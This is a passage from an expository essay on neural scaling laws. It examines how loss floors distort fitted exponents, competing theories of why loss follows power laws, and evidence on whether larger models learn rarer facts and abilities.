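The value of k also bears on the quantization model's assumption of a strict bottleneck, in which the network learns as many quanta as the scarcer resource allows. Suppose that a model's limited size alone would cause an excess loss of 0.1 nats, and its limited data alone would cause the same. With a strict bottleneck, the excess loss is 0.1 nats. If the two losses add up, as in the Hoffmann formula (k = 1), it is 0.2. With k = 0.31 it is 0.124, and with the 0.41 that Videau and colleagues found for Farseer it is 0.133. Both are closer to the strict bottleneck.

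This gives some support to that part of the model, but it doesn't favour rare items over weak directions of variation, because Maloney and colleagues' formula for the spectrum view, L₀·(1/N + 1/D)^α, has the same form, with a = b = 1 and k = α. The evidence for a bottleneck is also weaker in the original Hoffmann runs, where k was 0.77 and the excess loss in the example would be 0.17 nats.

### How leaving out the floor shrinks an exponent

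A fit that ignores the irreducible loss can get the exponent badly wrong. The refitted Hoffmann law for unlimited data is approximately

L = 1.82 + 482·N^-0.348

and it gives the following losses.

| Parameters | Loss above the floor (nats) | Total loss (nats) | Apparent exponent since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 1.77 | 3.59 | |
| 100 million | 0.80 | 2.61 | 0.14 |
| 1 billion | 0.36 | 2.17 | 0.08 |
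| 10 billion | 0.16 | 1.98 | 0.04 |

The reducible loss, meaning the loss above the floor, has an exponent of 0.348 throughout. The total loss falls more slowly because most of it can't be removed. Its apparent exponent at any point is 0.348 multiplied by the reducible share of the loss. With a billion parameters that share is 16%, so the apparent exponent is 0.057.

Fitting only the models between 100 million and a billion parameters, without a loss floor, would give an exponent of 0.08. That is close to the 0.076 that Kaplan and colleagues reported and the 0.083 that Michaud and colleagues found for Pythia. Exponents this small make the relation between α_N and α_D almost impossible to test. With α_N = 0.076, the quantization model predicts an α_D of 0.071, compared with 0.076 if the two exponents were equal.

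In January 2026, Barkeshli and colleagues refitted the average losses of six Pythia models from Michaud and colleagues' data. Adding a floor to the formula nearly doubled the exponent and cut the mean squared error of the fit almost tenfold. The smaller error is unsurprising, because the new formula has three adjustable numbers for six points. But text has irreducible uncertainty, so a fit with a floor is more believable than one without.

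The refit exponent of about 0.16 also changes the slope that Michaud and colleagues should have expected from their clusters of similar gradients, from -1.08 to about -1.16. This roughly halves the gap to the measured slope of -1.24.

This is weak evidence, because the measurement is too imprecise to distinguish between the old prediction, the new one, and the -1.35 that the refitted Hoffmann exponent would imply. If the method was as biased on Pythia as it was on the parity task, the true slope would be about -1.5, and the old and new predictions would both be wrong.

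In another measurement of Pythia, Michaud and colleagues found exponents between 0.037 and 0.06 for training steps. These are lower than the 0.077 their relation predicts from a parameter exponent of 0.083, whereas most of the other measured exponents are higher than predicted. None of these fits included a floor, so this isn't strong evidence against the relation either.

### What each view needs to know in advance

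The views differ in how much they predict, and in how much someone has to measure before they predict anything.

| Account | Prediction | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency view | α_N = α and α_D = α/(1+α) | The tail exponent of the items |
| Spectrum view, with fixed features | α_N = α_D = α | The spectrum of the features, and how the answer depends on each direction |
| Context view | A data exponent, γ/(2β) | Two statistics of the text |
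| Smooth surface (Sharma and Kaplan) | α_N = 4/d | The number of dimensions, d |
| Universal exponents (Liu and Gore) | α_N = α_D = 1/3 | No statistics of the data, if the targets are confident |

The claim that the exponents are universal is the easiest to disprove, because nobody can adjust it to fit a particular dataset. It matches the refitted Hoffmann runs well, with exponents of 0.348 and 0.366 that are both within two standard errors of 1/3, and it matches Videau and colleagues' own runs fairly well. The match is worse for the Farseer runs, where the exponents are 0.27 and 0.24. The coupled formula moves the exponents for both the Videau and Farseer runs further from 1/3.

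The context view has the best record of predicting a data exponent from measurements of the text. However, it doesn't predict an exponent for parameters, and its exponents aren't comparable with those from fits that include a floor.

For language, tests of the frequency and spectrum views have mostly taken one exponent from the loss and checked whether the other is consistent with it. The frequency view's simple relation between the exponents fails this test for the best-studied set of runs. Equality between the exponents passes for those runs but fails for others. In principle, researchers could measure the spectrum view's inputs in advance, but feature learning changes the spectrum during training, and a large language model has no obvious fixed set of features to measure.

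### Cutting off the tail

A stronger test would change the tail of the data and check whether the scaling law changes as predicted. Suppose that Hutter's memorising learner trains on data without any items beyond rank K, but the test still includes them. Its error is then roughly

error ≈ c₁·D^(-α/(1+α)) + c₂·K^-α

where c₁ and c₂ are constants. The first term keeps falling with more data, but the second doesn't, so the learning curve levels off. With α = 0.5, moving the cut from rank 10,000 to rank 1,000,000 lowers the final error to a tenth.

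Dohmatob and colleagues derived this result in *A Tale of Tails* (2024) to explain what happens when models train on text written by other models. Such text tends to lack rare material, because the model that produced it may never have learned that material and because common sampling methods avoid improbable words. Experiments with Llama 2 and with a transformer trained on arithmetic showed the predicted loss of scaling. Mixing in some real data could eventually restore the scaling.

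These experiments show that removing the tail can stop a model from improving on real data. They are weaker evidence that the tail sets the exponent, because almost any theory predicts that a model will do badly on material missing from its training data. Generated text may also have weaker long-range correlations than the original, so the context view could explain some of the same results.

In *Beyond neural scaling laws* (2022), Sorscher and colleagues ranked training examples by difficulty and removed some of them. Keeping the hard examples worked best when data were plentiful, and keeping the easy ones worked best when data were scarce. With a good ranking, the error of image classifiers fell faster than a power law as the pruned dataset grew.

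They attributed this to redundancy, since most new examples in a large random sample add little to what a network has already learned. This fits the frequency view up to a point. If Hutter's learner could choose its examples and never see an item twice, it would learn the D most common items from D examples. The error would fall as D^-α instead of D^(-α/(1+α)), so with α = 0.5, ten times the data would leave 32% of the error instead of 46%. The error would still follow a power law, because choosing examples well can't by itself remove an endless heavy tail. A lasting improvement beyond a power law would therefore need some other explanation, although image collections are finite and the experiments covered limited ranges.

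In Sorscher and colleagues' theory, which doesn't involve rare items, a simple classifier learns from examples drawn from a bell-shaped distribution. Its error falls as a power law because the examples are chosen at random, and can fall exponentially if someone selects the most informative ones instead.

### Later attempts to change the frequencies

Later experiments that changed how often things occur have had mixed results. In the Connect Four experiment in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, the relation between the tail exponent and the scaling exponent was not linear. It can't be linear over the whole range, because as the programs' choices become completely predictable, the tail exponent grows without limit while the scaling exponent approaches a fixed value.

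The same paper describes a chess experiment by Ruoss and colleagues (2024), who trained transformers on positions from human games. They sampled the positions either equally often or in proportion to their frequency in those games, which follows Zipf's law. Equal sampling gave better results on chess puzzles. This shows that training frequencies affect performance, but puzzles contain different positions from ordinary games, and comparing accuracy doesn't give a scaling exponent.

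Barkeshli and colleagues made some steps in their random walks more likely than others. On the 8,000-node graph, the parameter exponent went from 1.03 to 0.93 and the data exponent stayed at about 0.75. The change in the parameter exponent is smaller than its variation between dataset sizes. The uneven probabilities still didn't follow a power law, so this experiment doesn't test how changing a power-law tail affects the exponents.

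They made a more drastic cut in their simplified English, removing every pair of tokens that occurred five times or fewer before generating text from the pair counts. This discarded about 97 million of the 130 million distinct pairs, though these accounted for at most about 5% of pair occurrences in a collection of roughly 10 billion tokens. The loss on the resulting text still followed the clearest power law in the study. Unlike in *A Tale of Tails*, both the training and test text lacked the rare pairs. The result shows that a clean power law over the range of sizes they tested doesn't depend on the rarest pairs. Without a version that kept those pairs for comparison, we can't tell whether removing them changed the exponent.

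The tree grammars of Cagnetta and colleagues come closer to the test needed for the frequency view. In these grammars, changing the tail exponent of the rules changed the scaling exponent for classification but not for next-token prediction.

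## Does learning rarer structure mean new abilities?

Further scaling will keep revealing valuable structure only if the rare patterns in the data include useful abilities as well as obscure names and dates, and if larger networks can learn them. Many people expect this to happen because they think loss falls as models learn rarer patterns, but that explanation of the loss doesn't establish either condition.

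### Forecasting an ability from its frequency

In the quantization model, a network learns quanta in order of how often they help with prediction. If this frequency view is right, someone who knew how often an ability helps predict the training text could forecast the scale at which it would appear.

Suppose an ability helps with one token in a million, and models learn it after training on a billion tokens, which contain about 1,000 uses of it. An ability that helps with one token in a billion is 1,000 times rarer, so it needs 1,000 times the data, or a trillion tokens, to come up as often. If α is 0.5, it also needs 100 times the parameters. Nam and colleagues made this kind of forecast for parity skills.

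Researchers choose the frequency of each parity skill, but nobody knows how to measure the frequency of a real ability. Counting the multiplications in a body of text, for example, would not show how often a model needs to multiply, since it could have memorised many of the answers. Difficulty and prerequisites also affect when a network learns something, and an ability that depends on several quanta can't appear until the network has learned all of them.

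The arrival of a rare ability wouldn't be visible in the loss curve either. If each of the two abilities above lowers the loss by 2 nats whenever it is useful, the first lowers the mean loss by two millionths of a nat and the second by two billionths. The loss keeps falling only because there are so many rare items. With α = 0.5, a model must learn 100 times as many items to reach ones that are 1,000 times rarer, and doing so removes 90% of its remaining excess loss.

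### Early studies of rare knowledge

A fact's occurrences in training data are easier to count than a skill's. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted, for each of a set of trivia questions, the training documents that mentioned both the subject of the question and its answer. For a question about where Dante was born, they counted documents that mentioned both Dante and Florence. The largest BLOOM model, with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were about ten such documents, and more than 55% when there were 10,000.

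People who could consult the relevant Wikipedia page did best on the rarest questions, which suggests that rare questions aren't inherently harder. Kandpal and colleagues also retrained a model with 4.8 billion parameters after deleting the relevant documents for a sample of questions. Its accuracy fell sharply on questions that had originally had many relevant documents. This is good evidence that the documents matter, although in a manual check only about 60% of those counted as relevant contained useful information.

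The rise is much more gradual than the simplest frequency view suggests. In Hutter's model, an item's chance of being known rises from 10% to 90% when the item becomes about 22 times as common. BLOOM's accuracy rose only about 30 percentage points when the number of documents increased a thousandfold. Facts probably differ in how many mentions they need, and some mentions are more informative than others.

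Kandpal and colleagues estimated that a BLOOM model would need more than 10^18 parameters to match people on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents. They got this figure by extending a straight line far beyond the data. The estimate also assumes that the training text stays the same, so it is not a forecast for models trained on more text.

In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024), Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues counted how often 4,029 concepts occurred in five image-text training datasets, including only cases where the concept appeared in both the image and its caption. They tested 10 models that match images to descriptions and 24 that generate images. Performance rose linearly with the logarithm of a concept's frequency, so each equal gain took ten times as many examples as the last.

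The trend held even without the 50 million training samples most similar to the test images, and it also appeared with artificial training data. Models did much worse on "Let It Wag!", a new test set of rare concepts. The rare concepts may also be harder to recognize, since the tests include many bird species and aircraft types that look alike.

### Rare knowledge in current models

Newer models still know less about rare subjects. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 language models for ten academic references on each of 24 topics, then checked whether the references were real, accurate and relevant. The number of published papers on a topic stood in for its frequency in the training data. For 16 models with known sizes, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, they fitted

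quality = σ(1.48·log₁₀P + 0.46·log₁₀S - 5.19)

where P is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of papers, and σ is the sigmoid function. On this formula, a model that scores 0.50 on a topic would score 0.81 with ten times the parameters, or 0.61 if the topic had ten times as many papers. The formula explains 60% of the variation.

Larger models also recalled less-cited papers. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 correctly recalled papers with a median of 2,419 citations, while the median for the 405-billion-parameter version was 806. The frequency view predicts this, but the study is correlational, and the number of papers on a topic is a rough guide to how often the training text mentions any one of them.

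DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on preventing rural pupils from dropping out of school, a topic with only 32 papers. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on the second topic, though their published formula gives about 33 trillion. Both figures are far larger than the models they tested.

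*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested models on about 1,300 factual questions in seven tiers of obscurity, from well-known facts to the research fields of little-cited computer scientists. Across 93 models with published sizes, a tenfold increase in parameters raised the average score by about 16 percentage points. The gain was 7 points in the easiest tier, 30 in the fourth and 2 in the hardest. Models seem to learn rarer facts as they get larger, and these models seem to have learned the common facts but not yet the rarest.

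Some of this pattern comes from the design of the test. Li sorted the questions by the smallest of six reference models that could answer each one, and dropped any question that a smaller reference model got right but a larger one got wrong. Questions chosen this way tend to favour larger models, so the smooth trend is weaker evidence than it appears.

Earlier research found that the model size needed for a given score on reasoning tests halves about every three and a half months. If the same were true of facts, scores on factual questions should have risen by about 1.3 points a month for models of a fixed size. In 100 models released between September 2023 and June 2026, they rose by 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Letting models reason at length before answering added only 2.3 points on average.

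Li's explanation is that reasoning, unlike arbitrary facts, can be compressed. A short procedure can add any two numbers, but no procedure can work out the year a small museum opened. This explanation fits the data well, and it means progress on rare facts is a poor predictor of progress on reasoning.

### How small models lose rare tasks

The quantization model assumes that a small network fills its capacity before it learns the rare items. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) proposes instead that a small network starts to learn a rare task, but updates for common tasks overwrite what it has learned.

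The theory begins with a network of limited width that learns a mixture of simple regression tasks. Each task has many features, and a feature's utility is its task's frequency multiplied by the variance the feature explains. The best network keeps the features with the highest utility. Ranking features this way combines the frequency view with the spectrum view.

For example, suppose one task makes up 10% of the data and another 0.25%, and the j-th feature of each explains a variance of 1/j². The common task's sixth feature has a utility of 0.0028 and its seventh 0.0020. The rare task's first feature has a utility of 0.0025, so the network should learn six features of the common task before it learns any of the rare task's.

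During training, this competition works as follows.

1. An example of the rare task changes the weights slightly in its favour.
2. A narrow network hasn't finished learning the common tasks, so they keep producing strong updates to the same weights.
3. Those updates erase the change before the next rare example arrives.
4. A wider network has already learned most of what the common tasks require, so their updates are weak. The changes from rare examples survive and add up.

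The small network would have enough capacity for the rare task if it trained on that task alone. But in this theory, even perfect training would leave the rare feature out of a narrow network, because the common features reduce the loss more. The interference is therefore partly how the network's limited total capacity takes effect during training.

A better test of the mechanism changes only the timing. Huang and colleagues withheld the rare task for up to 1,280 steps and then supplied all the missed examples in one batch, so the task's overall frequency stayed the same. Narrow networks improved after each of these batches and then lost nearly all the gain, while wide ones kept much of it. A simple shortage of capacity would not explain why the spacing matters.

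They then trained language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text with two invented tasks mixed in. One was to compare tokens according to a hidden order, and the other was modular addition. The most frequent version of a task appeared about 1,000 times in each batch, and the rarest about once in ten batches. Only the larger models learned the rarer versions, and they also solved examples that were not in the training data, so they had learned more than a list of answers. Wide gaps between examples made learning worse here too.

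Gradient measurements also support the theory. In the billion-parameter model, updates from ordinary text were almost perpendicular to the direction that would improve the comparison task. In the 20-million-parameter model, the updates overlapped noticeably with that direction, although the overlap varied a lot from batch to batch.

This is some of the best evidence that larger models learn rarer things, because the experimenters controlled the frequencies. It also complicates the forecast. In the quantization model, the data limit depends on the total number of examples, so a longer run eventually learns a rare ability. But if interference is the obstacle, a small model may never learn that ability from the same mixture, however long it trains.

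Making the task more common in the training data may take fewer resources than building a larger model. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) studied how models learn to compare things such as the areas of countries. Its 163-million-parameter models could not reliably learn rare facts from natural text alone, so the training data also included synthetic text about those facts.

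### Power laws from shallow data

A more basic objection is that a power law in the loss is no evidence that a model is learning anything deep. In solvable models such as the one by Maloney and colleagues, the covariance spectrum and its relation to the target are enough to produce the scaling curve, so data with the same spectrum but no deeper structure could give the same curve. A model trained on cloud-like noise with the spectrum of photographs could improve smoothly over many orders of magnitude without learning anything about dogs or trees.

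Barkeshli and colleagues come close to demonstrating this for text with their simplified English. The version built only from pairs of tokens gave their clearest power law, but it contains no arguments, so a network trained on it can't learn to follow one.

Supporters of the frequency view can accept all of this and reply that their case depends on what the tail contains. Real text is full of rare facts and skills, and larger models learned some of them in the studies above. In the experiments on simplified English, the estimated loss floor was about 2.2 nats per token lower for the original web pages than for the version built from pairs, which also shows that real text has more for a model to learn.

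The reply is convincing, but its evidence of deeper structure comes from how low the loss can go and from direct tests of what models know, not from the straight line on logarithmic axes. A scaling curve that keeps falling is therefore not a reason to expect any particular new ability.

### Does value track frequency?

In the example with α = 0.5, the number of items the network has learned grows 100-fold while the excess loss falls to a tenth. How large a gain this is depends on how people value the items. Most of the benefit comes early if they need each item about as often as it appears in the training text, but 99% of it comes from the rare items if every item is equally valuable.

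Neither assumption is likely to be right. A line from a forgotten football report and a step in an unusual proof may be equally rare, and training favors whichever reduces the loss more. Amodei's worry that the tokens that matter most for a skill might be too rare is a version of this problem. Larger AlphaZero networks also got worse at some games where common positions mattered little for winning.

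Developers can change the training mixture. For image-text models, *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training* (2026) reports that showing rare concepts more often gave better results on them than a standard method that processed twice as many samples, with almost no loss on common concepts. Accuracy still rose roughly with the logarithm of frequency, though some common categories did badly. When developers choose the mixture, the order in which a model learns things depends partly on their priorities and less on natural frequencies.

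A model also doesn't need to store every rare fact in its main network. When Kandpal and colleagues gave models a paragraph containing the answer, accuracy improved most on questions about rare facts and no longer rose with the number of relevant training documents. *Pretraining with hierarchical memories* (2025) describes small models that keep rare knowledge in separate banks of parameters and match ordinary models with twice as many parameters. Methods like these take fewer resources than scaling up, so they make learning rare facts through scale less valuable, even if the frequency view is right about how scale works.

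### Combining common parts

An ability can be rare in the data even when it only combines concepts that are each fairly common. Suppose that 1,000 concepts each appear independently in one example in 1,000. A particular pair appears together once in a million examples, and a particular trio once in a billion. A learner that had to see every combination would need an enormous amount of data, but one that can combine concepts only has to learn the 1,000 concepts and a general way to combine them.

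Reasoning probably works at least partly like this, since a long calculation can be unique even though every step is routine. If a problem takes ten steps and a model gets each one right independently 80% of the time, it solves the whole problem 11% of the time. At 95% per step it solves 60% of such problems, and at 99% it solves 90%. Small improvements in common skills could therefore produce what looks like a new ability, much earlier than the frequency of the whole problem would suggest.

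Li's results fit this account, because newer small models have caught up with older, larger ones on reasoning but not on rare facts. But the results don't establish it, because the newer models may have trained on many more worked solutions. Reasoning steps would then be more common in their data, and the frequency view would fit the results equally well.

Work on images suggests that how well models combine concepts depends on the kind of concept. People seldom write "yellow banana", because the colour is obvious, but *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) notes that models handle such pairs well. Yellow looks much the same on a banana as on anything else. A concept like "before" is harder, since a scene before a game looks very different from one before an exam. Captions that could teach reasoning about time also make up only about 0.2% of the data.

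*Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) found in controlled experiments that adding a greater variety of concepts and combinations to the training data improved performance on new combinations, while adding more examples of the same kind did not. The extra variety could count as extra rare items under the frequency view, but here it helped models handle combinations they had never seen.

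Models can still be worse at combining concepts when the concepts themselves are rare. *Imbalance in Balance* (2025) tested image generators on pairs of concepts with similar frequencies and found that the generators failed more often when the concepts were rare. The test was small, with 75 captions for each frequency range.

Better scores on common combinations can also be misleading. *Better Retrieval, Not Better Binding* (2026) examined models that search first-person video for actions such as cutting an onion. More exposure to a verb and noun together was associated with better search results, but not with being better at identifying which action belonged with which object.
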